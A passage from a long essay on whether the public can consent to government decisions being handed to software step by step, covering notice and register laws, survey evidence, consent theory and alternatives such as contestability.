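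The duty to inform people about high-risk systems is also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported that month.

Britain has instead loosened Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows most solely automated decisions, provided that the organisation gives the person information about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain restricted. The duty to inform is well designed in one way, because it covers decisions about a particular person, and people need to be told about their own case to recognise that software was involved.

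It has large exceptions, though. Police can omit the safeguards to avoid prejudicing an investigation, for example, as long as a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if no human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, so the rule doesn't apply if someone could have intervened but didn't. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

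The ICO takes a stricter view of ordinary organisations. Its draft guidance requires human involvement to be active and not a token, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. But organisations first decide for themselves whether their reviewers meet that standard, and they may judge generously. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without all the required safeguards. It told employers to inform candidates better. These employers had volunteered, so others may well be doing worse.

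### New York's test of notices

New York City has tried notices in hiring since July 2023 under Local Law 144. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or employees seeking promotion must commission a yearly audit of how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups, publish a summary and notify candidates. The notice must mention that candidates can request an alternative process, but employers need not provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

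For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices as a job applicant might. In autumn 2023 they spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 web pages. They also found it hard to tell the required notices from diversity statements, privacy policies and other legal text.

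This does not mean 97% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have emailed the notice after people applied, which the students would have missed because they didn't apply. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing notice is a breach. The law makes this more likely by leaving employers to judge whether it applies. It covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer bases decisions on a software score and an interview, the law applies when the score counts for 51%, but the employer can say that it doesn't when the score counts for 49%.

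The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, which is unknown. If one in ten did, the 18 audits would mean that almost half complied. If six in ten did, the figure would be about 8%. Of the 26 employers that replied when the researchers contacted them, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One of the other three said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. If that is typical, a law about notices can change what employers do even if few applicants read the notices.

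The documents were also of little practical use. None of the audit reports explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply, and only three notices mentioned the types of data involved. Consumer Reports took part in the study, and its *New Research* concludes that the law cannot rely on job seekers to find or use the disclosures.

Enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published. New York State's Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. That department had checked 32 published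 bias audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller found at least 17 possible breaches in the same set. The city agreed to most of the recommendations, so the record from before 2026 may understate how well the law can work with better enforcement.

### A right that people don't know they have

A notice is more useful to people who know what they can ask for next. In April 2025, the research firm Invior surveyed 1,480 Dutch adults for the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which published the results a year later. According to the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026), 84% knew that organisations must tell them in advance how their data will be used, but 37% did not know that they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

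Fewer respondents probably knew about the right to human intervention than the 63% who said they did. The list of rights they saw included an invented one, "the right not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed that they had it. If everyone who knew about human intervention said so, and 37% of the rest also claimed to know about it, then only about 41% really knew (41% plus 37% of the remaining 59% is roughly 63%). This estimate may be too low, since the invented right resembles Article 22, and someone who half remembered the real one might have picked it.

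The survey also tested whether people would suspect software when a notice didn't mention it. Most respondents (87%) thought an algorithm was probably behind a run of adverts for party supplies after a search for them. Only 39% thought so about repeated rejections by large employers, and 36% about a person who had waited years for social housing without being invited to a viewing. The housing story was that of a real man, Jason, who asked to see the data held about him and discovered that software had wrongly excluded him because of an error in calculating his income. He had a legal right to see the data, but he had to suspect that something was wrong before he could use it.

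Nineteen per cent of respondents said an organisation had made an adverse decision about them that it couldn't explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the regulator and 39% did nothing. The most common reasons for not complaining were that people didn't know they could (31%) or didn't know where or how to (27%). Only 18% saw no point in complaining. Better notices could help people who lack this information, although the answers don't show whether software made the decisions.

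The 44% is much higher than the 10% or less in the earlier examples of a benefits office that hears only six complaints. People probably remember the decisions they fought better than those they let go, and only 15% of the panel members Invior invited completed the survey. Even so, many people seem to complain about a decision when they can see it is unexplained. People who receive a plausible letter with an official's name on it may complain much less often.

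### How much people want to read

Surveys show what people don't know, but not which facts would help them. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, wanted to know what to publish about tools such as software that shortlists job applicants, decides where police officers patrol or spots cars parked without a permit. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes how 32 members of the British public designed their own disclosures for these tools over three rounds of discussions and online tasks.

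At first, participants wanted to know nearly everything. When they imagined coming across the information in ordinary life, they asked for less and settled on two tiers. The people affected should be told up front, by letter or sign for instance, what the software does, why the authority uses it, and how to ask a question. Everything else should be available online for anyone who looks. Participants expected to look only if they had a problem, and expected experts and journalists to read the details for them.

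Participants wanted more active notice where the stakes were higher. They thought job applicants should hear about the software before deciding whether to apply, while a website was enough for the parking system. For shortlisting, they also wanted to know where the algorithm's part "begins and ends". But when they ranked information for all three uses, human oversight came sixth out of ten and went into the second tier. People reading a notice built to their general design would learn that software was involved but not how much it decided.

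BritainThinks expected publication to raise understanding and trust only slightly, because few people would seek the information out. Participants predicted that more information would make them trust the software more, but one man's trust in the shortlisting tool fell from 2 out of 10 to 1 over the research. The group was too small to generalize from such changes. More broadly, the Dutch directorate for digital government (DG Digitalisering & Overheidsorganisatie, 2026) acknowledges that research at Utrecht University has qualified its belief that government transparency builds trust. Lower trust isn't necessarily a failure, because an accurate notice about a system that makes many mistakes should make people trust it less.

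Notices can also have unintended effects. *Null Compliance* cites earlier research in which employers' equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers, and concludes that disclosure helps only some people in some circumstances. It also cites a calculation that people would need hundreds of hours a year to read the privacy information websites already provide. In the Dutch focus groups, a parent said that their daughter and her whole class click "agree" without reading.

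If the benefits office notified every claimant each time it ranked them, it would send 40,000 notices a month, and only one in 40 would lead to a review. A claimant would receive 12 a year and might reasonably stop opening them. She would then be no better informed in the month her ranking led to a review. Similarly, testers who approved a program's requests became worse at catching dangerous ones after 50 or more, even though each request required a click, which a notice does not.

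The office could instead write only to the 1,000 people it reviews. This would keep the notices rare, but the other 39,000 would never learn that the office scores them, and people would mainly hear about the software alongside bad news. A fair compromise might be to explain the scoring once, when someone first claims, and then send a specific notice whenever the score has consequences.

None of this research measured how notices about automated decisions affect the people who receive them in real life. An office could test this fairly cheaply by adding a sentence about the software to a random half of its letters. A month later, researchers would ask both groups who they thought had decided their case, and compare the groups' complaints. If both groups gave the same answers, the notice would not even have made people recognize the software's role. If the answers differed only in the first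 few months, people would probably have stopped paying attention to the notices.

### What the registers contain

Registers have grown quickly, particularly in the Netherlands, where the childcare benefits scandal gave politicians a strong reason to support one. The Dutch register held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, 40% more than eleven months earlier, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing a tool and a public collection of completed records, began in 2021 and became compulsory for central government in 2024. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records in May 2025, and the OECD's later *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*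 subsequently counted 136.

The US federal government has required agencies to list their uses of AI since an executive order in December 2020. Four years later, the White House budget office counted more than 1,700 uses.

| Register | Size | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1,450 descriptions, with 513 organisations taking part (June 2026) | More than 100 of 342 municipalities had published nothing |
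| United Kingdom | 136 records from 73 public bodies (August 2026) | Councils and police forces need not publish |
| United States | More than 1,700 uses of AI (December 2024) | The military, intelligence agencies, state governments, and software that only follows fixed rules |

These totals can't show which government has automated most. A Dutch town's parking system might appear on the national register, but a British town's probably wouldn't, because publication is only recommended outside central government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. When a member of parliament asked in February 2026 whether the British government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister pointed to the transparency records. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) shows that these records cover only tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public.

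It is hard to say how much is missing from each register without a complete list to compare it with. The Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, estimated that after two years the Dutch register held 2% of the government's algorithms with a significant effect on people. The register has grown since. A letter from the Dutch finance ministry, Ministerie van Financiën, gives firmer figures for fewer algorithms. The tax office had identified 84 such algorithms and covered 39 of them in 35 published descriptions, grouping some together. It had a schedule for the rest. Customs had published all 48 of its own. The benefits service, which now runs the childcare benefit at the centre of the scandal, was not due to publish until 2026.

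Britain met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. But the target excluded arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that deliver many services, according to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. New York City listed a record number of tools in March 2026, City & State New York (2026) reports, but like Britain it still relies on agencies to declare what they use, so an agency that doesn't think of its spreadsheet as an algorithm will leave it out.

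### Who reads them for everyone else

Neither the Dutch nor the British government seems to publish figures on who consults its register, and BritainThinks gives little reason to expect many claimants to consult one. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how far the British records increase public understanding and trust. It says it analysed the published records but gives no results, and the records alone can't show what readers thought of them.

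Registers are more promising as a tool for professionals. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) describes a cycle in which elected representatives set limits, authorities disclose what they use, and audit offices, ombudsmen and the media investigate and report back. People in these roles were important in earlier scandals, and with a register they can at least start with the name of a system and the authority that uses it.

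One objection is that registers let an authority say it has told the public, even though a claimant would still have to know that the register exists, guess which entry applies to her, understand it and find out how to complain. This objection is strongest where an entry replaces a notice. If she also receives a notice, the register could save her effort, because a lawyer who finds a fault in one entry can act for everyone it affects, as legal aid lawyers did against Robodebt.

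But journalists and lawyers also have limited time to read 1,450 descriptions, and what they learn depends on what officials choose to write. A 2016 entry for Robodebt might have described data matching that the department had used for decades, with an online form for claimants to correct their details. That description would have been true, and it would have given a reporter no particular reason to look more closely. To find the problem, she would have needed to know already about the income averaging and the reversed burden of proof.

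### A list of systems is not a history of decisions

The Algorithm Register describes, for example, a tool that the Dutch health inspectorate uses to choose which new care providers to look at first. The listing gives the tool's purpose, category, type of impact assessment, status ("in use") and date of last change. This is useful to someone who wants to know about the tool today, but the listing doesn't show how inspectors chose providers before, how often they now depart from the software's order, or how many other steps in the same inspection are automated.

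The table applies this to gradual delegation at the benefits office, assuming that the office keeps an honest register entry for each piece of decision-making software and follows Article 22.

| Step | Change in the register | Specific notice under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Files move onto computers | None | No |
| 2. Software flags files that break a fixed rule | New entry | No |
| 3. A risk score ranks all claimants | New entry | No, if caseworkers really review the files |
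| 4. Letters go out unless a caseworker cancels them | Perhaps an edited description | Doubtful, since caseworkers can still check every letter |
| 5. Ten caseworkers become one | None | Yes, for the 860 people whose letters nobody checks |

At step five, a notice could tell people what the register leaves out, but only if the office admits that most of them no longer get the review described in its written procedure. The ICO's findings on recruitment suggest that organisations often don't recognise when their decisions are made without human review. Even with a notice, the 860 would learn only that software had decided their case, not that a caseworker had checked every such letter a month earlier.

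A register would be much more informative if the office published each month how many letters it sent and how many a caseworker had checked, and kept the old figures online. A reporter could then see the number checked fall from 1,000 out of 1,000 to 140 out of 1,000 without understanding the software. The number of letters that caseworkers cancelled would also be worth publishing, but it would be harder to interpret, because a fall could mean that the software had improved or that the remaining caseworker had stopped looking closely.

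## Can the public consent to a change it has not noticed?

An official who defends an automated system can usually point to a law, a budget, perhaps a register entry, and a small number of complaints. She may conclude from these that the public has accepted the system. Critics can reply with an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. If software makes or largely settles a public decision, the decision is legitimate only if the public has consented to software having that role.
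2. People can consent to something only if they know what it is.
3. Most people don't know that software has this role.
4. Therefore the public has not consented, and the decision is not legitimate.

A decision is legitimate here if the state is morally justified in imposing it on people. The conclusion follows from the premises, so rejecting it means rejecting at least one of them. Fewer than one in five British adults had heard of AI in welfare decisions, but nine in ten had heard of facial recognition in policing, so the argument is much stronger against the welfare software.

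The conclusion also contains two claims, that nobody consented and that the decisions are illegitimate, and a person can accept one without the other. The first depends only on what consent requires and what people know, while the second also assumes that the decisions require consent, which many philosophers deny.

### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the person consenting may act. A woman who lets a friend manage her money gives him such a right and takes on a duty not to obstruct him. Simmons writes that consent must be intentional, knowing and voluntary, though it can be insincere.

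Express consent is consent given in words or by a clear act, such as signing a form. Public bodies seldom ask for it. The GDPR lets an organisation rely on a person's explicit consent to a solely automated decision, but a claimant who ticks the box agrees only for herself, and she may tick it because she needs the money. Even spoken consent may not be voluntary. When police in Los Angeles asked to search more than 30,000 cars in 2006, over 98% of drivers agreed, according to research quoted in Smith's *Republican Policing*. In an Ohio study, the rate was 90 to 95%, and drivers said they had agreed because they thought they had no choice.

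Few people have ever expressly consented to their government, so the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke relied on tacit consent, which people give without saying anything. He argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or travels on its roads tacitly consents to its government. Simmons objects that Locke counts these acts as consent whatever the person means by them. Locke's test would also mean that even the worst governments have their people's consent, because people live in every state and use its roads. Similarly, if claiming a benefit meant accepting how the office decides, Michigan's fraud software would have had as much consent as the most careful caseworker.

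In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its country. He doubted that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would have to leap into the ocean to leave it. Staying on board would not show that he consented to the captain's authority. Hume thought we can infer consent only where a person believes the matter depends on his choice. Hardly any claimant believes she can choose how a benefits office reaches its decisions.

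Hume also described something like a shifting baseline. He wrote that people at first regard a new ruling family as usurpers, but time "accustoms the nation" to treat them as lawful princes, and eventually most people never ask where the authority came from. Their acceptance doesn't show that anyone agreed at the start. If the same happens with software, a survey finding that people are content with a twenty-year-old system is little evidence of whether they would have agreed to its introduction.

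Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were properly informed and asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Doctors rely on something similar when they treat an unconscious patient who would presumably agree, but that is because they can't ask her. A government can ask the public, so it has less excuse for guessing. Still, if most informed people would refuse an arrangement, that is a reason to doubt that it treats them acceptably.

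### When silence counts

Simmons accepts tacit consent in some cases. In his example, a company chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. If the members stay silent, they have consented and must turn up on Tuesday. Their silence counts as consent because the situation meets all five conditions Simmons requires. The table applies these conditions to the hypothetical benefits office that handed over its decisions in five steps.

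| What silence needs in order to count as consent | The board meeting | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| People know that the situation calls for their consent | The chairman asks for objections | Nobody asks, and most claimants don't know that anything is changing |
| They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how | Members can speak up at once | No such period exists, though anyone can write to the office |
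| They can tell when the period ends | The chairman moves on | The office never indicates that the matter is closed, and another step may follow |
| They can object fairly easily | Members need only speak | An appeal concerns one payment, not the way the office decides |
| Objecting does not cost them dearly | Nothing happens to a member who objects | A claimant who refuses to let software score her may have to give up the benefit |

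Simmons allows that members can still consent if they are nervous about speaking to the chairman, but not if the chairman has objectors dismissed and imprisoned. Losing the money that pays the rent seems closer to dismissal than to nervousness. A taxpayer who has never claimed a benefit could object without penalty, but he is less likely to know there is anything to object to.

Better disclosure would help with some of these conditions. Suppose the office had published its plan for the risk score before step three, written to all 40,000 claimants and given them twelve weeks to reply. Claimants who read the letter would have known that the office wanted their view, how to give it and by when. But they would still have had to accept the score if they wanted the payment. The consultation also would not have covered the staff cut at step five, which left most of the letters unchecked.

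A favourable poll can't replace consent either. The web page *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* summarises an earlier article in which Simmons distinguishes consenting, which is an act, from approving, which is an attitude. A board member who dislikes the Tuesday meeting may still consent to it because she is embarrassed to be the only objector. Someone who tells a pollster that she approves of software in benefits offices has not authorised any office to use it, because nobody asked her for permission.

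These conditions are strict enough to be a problem for the critics too. Simmons concludes that few people, if any, have consented to their governments, expressly or tacitly. By that standard, the public didn't consent to the officials who decided claims before the software did. A critic who objects only to the software therefore needs a reason to think that it requires the public's consent if the officials didn't.

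### Would people agree if they knew?

The closest thing to a test of informed consent is a British experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025). The researchers analysed answers from 1,198 people on the online research platform Prolific, selected to resemble the British population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three descriptions of how a government might handle tax returns, welfare applications and the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned participants one of five versions of the description.

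One version described officials doing the work, slowly and with occasional mistakes. Another described AI doing it faster and more cheaply. The other three repeated the benefits of AI, and each added a different warning: the government had laid off so many staff that it could no longer check or replace the AI, citizens could hardly challenge the AI's decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over its decisions.

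| What participants read | Trust in government | Sense of losing control, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | About 4.5 |
| Benefits, and the government depends on AI | Lower than with officials | 5.43 |
| Benefits, and decisions are hard to challenge | Lower than with officials | 5.36 |
| Benefits, and nobody can see how AI decides | Lower than with officials | 5.43 |

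Describing the benefits raised people's trust but also made them feel somewhat less in control. The warnings had much larger effects. The share of participants who felt a loss of control (scoring above the middle of the scale) was 45% when officials did the work and 82% when the government depended on AI. After the researchers named a risk, 66% to 71% of participants wanted the state to use less AI, depending on the risk.

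(Wuttke and colleagues print 45.4% both for the share who felt a loss of control in the version with officials and for the share in that version who wanted *more* AI. This may be a coincidence or a slip. The averages in the table show the same pattern, so the main result doesn't depend on it.)

A government that publicised only the benefits could therefore win trust from people who would feel differently if they knew the rest. This is a problem for treating public approval as a form of consent. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". People welcome the early gains, so officials use AI more widely, and later people learn about the drawbacks and withdraw their support. The experiment imitated the later stage by telling people about the drawbacks straight away, but it didn't follow anyone over time, so the sequence remains a prediction.

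The experiment also can't show what the British public would decide about an actual system. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the participants came from an online panel, not a random sample of the country, and had nothing to lose or gain from their answers. The warnings were also strongly worded. In the tax scenario, participants read that the authority was "at the mercy of the AI system" and that errors had already occurred whose cause nobody had the expertise to find. People might react much more calmly to neutral information, such as the actual error rate and the number of staff left to check the system's work.

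No group read a similar warning about human officials, for instance that they favour some applicants and nobody can find out why. Such a warning might well have lowered trust too, so the experiment can't separate dislike of AI from dislike of any authority that seems out of control.

In a fairer test, researchers would give a random sample of claimants the facts, good and bad, about their own office as it is now and as it was before the software, then ask which arrangement they would choose. Their answers would be good evidence of hypothetical consent, but a claimant who preferred the software in a survey would still not have authorised anything.

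### A majority for every step

Even if everyone knows about each change and the government asks for their consent every time, the public can still end up with an arrangement it would have rejected.

Imagine a state with ten kinds of benefit and 100 voters, with ten voters claiming each kind. Once a year, the government proposes that software should decide one kind of claim without a caseworker. The 90 people who don't claim that benefit would pay slightly less tax, worth 1 point to each. The ten who do would lose the caseworker they relied on, leaving each worse off by 15 points. The proposal passes by 90 votes to ten. The same happens each year with another benefit, until software decides all ten kinds of claim.

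Suppose 100 people vote on ten changes, one at a time. Each change gives 90 people 1 point and takes 15 points from the other 10, with a different 10 losing each time. If people vote for the changes that benefit them, every change passes with 90% of the vote, but everyone ends up 6 points worse off. All 100 would have voted against the ten changes together.

| Effect of each step | Vote on each step | Effect of all ten steps on each voter | Vote on all ten together |
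|---|---|---|---|
| 90 people gain 1, ten people lose 15 | 90 to 10 in favour | 9 − 15 = −6 | 100 to 0 against |
| 90 people gain 1, ten people lose 5 | 90 to 10 in favour | 9 − 5 = +4 | 100 to 0 in favour |
| 90 people lose 1, ten people gain 15 | 90 to 10 against | 15 − 9 = +6 | 100 to 0 in favour |

Nobody in this example is ignorant, forgetful or irrational. If one person with consistent preferences liked each arrangement better than the one before it, she would also like the last better than the first. A majority might not, because it contains different people each time. The example requires that people mind losing their own caseworker much more than they value the small saving when someone else loses theirs. That seems plausible for people who depend on a benefit, but if the loss were only 5 points, the majority would give the same answer on each step and on the total change.

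The bottom row matters to anyone who wants a public vote on each step as a safeguard. If every step leaves most people slightly worse off and helps a few people a lot, voters would reject each one, even if the steps together would benefit everyone. Voting on each step can therefore block good automation as well as allow bad automation.

A single person can also approve each of ten steps but reject their combined result if she compares each step only with the recent past, as people did in the earlier example of an office that automated another 4% of its cases each year.

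Consent covers only what people were asked to approve, so voters can approve every step without approving the total, even though the total is just the sum of the steps. The voters in the example authorised ten changes, but no one asked them whether software should decide every claim. Someone could reply that legislators always work step by step, and that voters could have looked ahead. This is a fair point if the government announced all ten changes at the beginning. If it proposed each one as a separate cost-saving measure, voters would have had to guess what was coming.

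In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described technological drift, in which societies end up with technological arrangements they never decided on. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he compared the way people accept new technologies to sleepwalking. He thought people judge a new technology by whether it works as a tool and overlook that, like a law, it also settles how they will live together. He also argued that people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is first introduced, because money, equipment and habits later make the choice hard to change.

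Winner's account of sleepwalking fits the overall change better than the individual steps, since someone decided on each step. The politicians who approved the changes to Dutch student grants made conscious decisions, but on narrower questions, such as whether to buy a computer or standardise a form. Nobody asked them whether officials should stop judging applications.

### Consent through representatives

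Defenders of automated systems can object that the critics ask for a kind of consent no public has ever given. Most people couldn't describe how any government office works. Voters elect representatives, who pass laws and approve budgets, and ministers and officials decide how to carry them out. On this view, the public consents to the people who choose the procedures, and it needn't know whether they choose a clerk, a form or a computer.

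This objection is strong where legislators knew what they were approving. The Dutch Student Finance Act of 1986 set out the assessment in detail, so there is a reasonable case that the public agreed to automated student grants. Britain's Parliament has also permitted most solely automated decisions, but it did so in general terms, without considering any particular office's risk score.

Representatives can't consent on the public's behalf to something they don't know about. Australians had elected the ministers who approved Robodebt, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out income averaging, so neither voters nor Cabinet had agreed to the method that caused most of the harm.

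It is also unclear how much a general permission covers. The friend who manages a woman's money doesn't need to ask her before buying a calculator, and she probably won't mind if he gets a program that suggests investments and he weighs each one. If the program then starts to trade by itself unless he stops it, and he eventually no longer looks, most people would say he should have asked her at some point, because she chose him, although they may disagree about when. Citizens who accept that officials have discretion over their claims can similarly argue that they expected officials to exercise it themselves. This gives the critic a reason to treat software differently from the clerk, although the reason is weaker where the rules leave no room for judgement, as with much of income tax.

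Representation also depends on voters being able to change their minds. Wuttke and colleagues list dependency as one of three risks of delegating to AI, because a government that loses its expert staff may be unable to take the task back. Voters' power to withdraw consent therefore shrinks as those staff leave, even if every election is free and fair.

### Waiting for the fire alarm

Legislators can keep control of government offices without inspecting every one. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can supervise agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress itself checks a sample of an agency's work for problems. With a "fire alarm", it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency does, complain about it and seek a remedy, and it responds to their complaints. Congress may appear to neglect an agency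 when it is relying on other people to report trouble.

If this works, the public need not notice much. The few people a system treats badly would complain, legislators would hear the complaints and correct the problem, and officials who expected this would behave better from the start. Legislators could then take the absence of complaints as a sign that an agency was doing roughly what the public wanted.

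The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence that a system is harmless when harmful systems reliably set one off. Suppose half of all automated systems do serious harm, and harmless systems never set off an alarm. If 90% of harmful systems set one off within a year, a system that has been quiet for a year has about a 9% chance of being harmful (5 out of every 55 quiet systems). If only 20% of harmful systems set one off, the chance is 44% (40 out of 90), so a year without an alarm gives legislators very little evidence that a system is harmless.

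The case of Michigan's fraud software suggests that complaints can be slow to alert legislators to a problem, since most of the people it wrongly accused never appealed. People who don't know a system exists can still complain about its results, but those complaints will reach legislators as stories about lost letters and unhelpful staff.

Alarms also depend on organisations that can notice them. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones and get less attention from watchdog groups and the shrinking state-level press. An argument about Congress may therefore apply poorly to a state unemployment agency, and perhaps even less well to local offices. State and local agencies make many decisions about benefits, policing and child welfare.

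Bawn, in *Comment on Lupia and McCubbins*, points out a different weakness. Legislators can't simply believe the people who raise alarms, because those people are by definition affected by an agency's decisions. A claimant wrongly accused of fraud by software sounds much like a guilty one who denies it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, addressed this problem by modeling when legislators can learn from what others tell them. Legislators have more reason to believe a complaint when many people who don't know one another make it, as eventually happened with Robodebt.

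If legislators received a complaint every time a decision hurt someone who could tell, they could control harmful systems, but the public would still have no say in the rest. If software took over a whole office's work and made no more mistakes than the staff had, nobody would complain about the software, and the public would still not have considered whether it wanted the change.

### Does legitimacy need consent at all?

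Some people would say that if software pays the right people the right amount sooner, there is no need to worry about whether the public consented to it. Danaher takes this view seriously in *The Threat of Algocracy*. His example is a tax agency with too few staff to find evasion in large pools of financial data. Software could find patterns the staff would miss, and the recovered tax would pay for public services. He also discusses the argument that software could be fairer than officials, whose prejudices may affect whom they investigate, though programmers can build in prejudices of their own.

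Danaher doesn't think that good outcomes are enough. If only results mattered, a court could justify treating witnesses cruelly whenever that produced more accurate verdicts. If only procedure mattered, a process that plainly led to bad decisions would be legitimate as long as it treated everyone with respect. He therefore counts both, and argues that "algocracy", in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit how people can take part in them, threatens the procedural side:

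1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algorithms is a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher distinguishes the worry that systems are *hidden*, which concerns data gathered without people's consent, from the worry that they are *opaque*, meaning that people couldn't understand them even if they looked. Danaher's argument concerns the second worry, so it would still apply if a public knowingly voted for software that no one understands. Robodebt's income averaging was hidden, but it was simple arithmetic that any claimant could have followed, so the argument from consent applies to it more easily than Danaher's does.

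Danaher does share the concern about small steps. He writes that the threat "can sneak up on us" because people adopt systems for good reasons, starting with ones they can follow, and these later turn into systems that nobody can follow. In his example, software in an Amazon warehouse places each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher doubts that human review solves the problem, because reviewers may not be able to understand the system, and if only a few experts can, the public has to defer to them instead. He adds that it may be very hard to insist on understandable systems after opaque ones have taken over.

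Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity doesn't by itself make a government illegitimate, but does when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties that officials owe them. An algorithm doesn't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that critics need a different basis for their objection. This challenge is relevant to a system that governs entirely by itself. The benefits office, however, still owes claimants lawful decisions and reasons for them, whether a caseworker or a program produces the result. If it uses software that it can't explain, it has failed in its own duty.

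In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2019) offers the main alternative to consent. He thinks a state is legitimate if its citizens share equally in controlling what it does in their name, and that they must be able to contest its laws and decisions. This doesn't require each citizen to consent. Pettit also rejects the idea that a state earns legitimacy by delivering benefits. He draws on the republican tradition, which goes back to writers on ancient Rome and holds that a person is unfree if she lives at someone else's mercy, even if her master is kind.

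Smith applies this idea to the police, who in Britain have long claimed to operate "by consent". The Home Office says this means the common consent of the public, and that no individual can withdraw theirs. Smith asks what would then show that the public had *not* consented. If only mass revolt would, almost any police force would count as having consent. He proposes judging a force by whether the people it stops, searches and arrests can effectively challenge its actions, and whether the public can deliberate about how to regulate it. Smith's question could also apply to a minister who infers consent from a lack of protest about software.

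If contestability replaces consent, critics can still object to hidden systems, because people can't challenge a decision effectively without knowing how the office reached it. But contestability is much easier to achieve. Consent would require most of the public to know about the software. For contestability, a good start would be to ensure that the 1,000 people the benefits office's software selects each month know it selected them and can get someone with real authority to review the decision.

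This standard also divides the cases more sensibly. The Dutch student grants office let software decide, but a person examined the case if a student objected. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove their debts, and their successful appeals didn't help anyone else. Neither system had the informed consent of most people it affected, but the Dutch one seems far more defensible.

A supporter of consent can answer that the chance to contest a decision comes too late. A landlord who lets himself into his tenants' flats is not excused by a good complaints procedure, because he needed their permission first. This is a good reply where the decision belonged to the person affected, such as whether a hospital may operate on her. But a claimant never had the right to decide her own claim, so the office isn't taking a choice away from her.

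The public is entitled to choose how the state decides claims in general, but individual appeals do little to protect that choice. A claimant who wins her appeal gets her money back, but the software goes on ranking the other 39,999 people. Most of them have no decision to appeal against in a given month. To contest the arrangement, they would need to know that it exists and compare how the office works now with how it worked before the delegation began.

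## How could the public approve or refuse a change made in small steps?

The public can judge how an office makes decisions, and not just a single decision on appeal, only if elected representatives or a group of citizens review the system itself. American cities, the French parliament and the Canadian government have all tried versions of this, but nearly all of those versions cover one system or one change at a time.

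### A council vote on every police technology

In June 2016, Santa Clara County in California became the first place in the United States to require its elected board to vote on each surveillance technology. By January 2022, 22 local governments had similar laws, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet urging Portland, Oregon, to pass one. Many of these laws draw on a model bill from the civil liberties group ACLU (2024) that requires council approval.

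Some of the tools these laws cover only record, while others help make decisions. An automated licence plate reader photographs passing cars and alerts police when a number matches one they are looking for. In San Francisco, a reader misread one digit of Denise Green's plate. No officer checked the reading, and seven officers pointed guns at her. The city later paid her $495,000. The alert had largely settled the decision to stop her, so this was automated decision-making.

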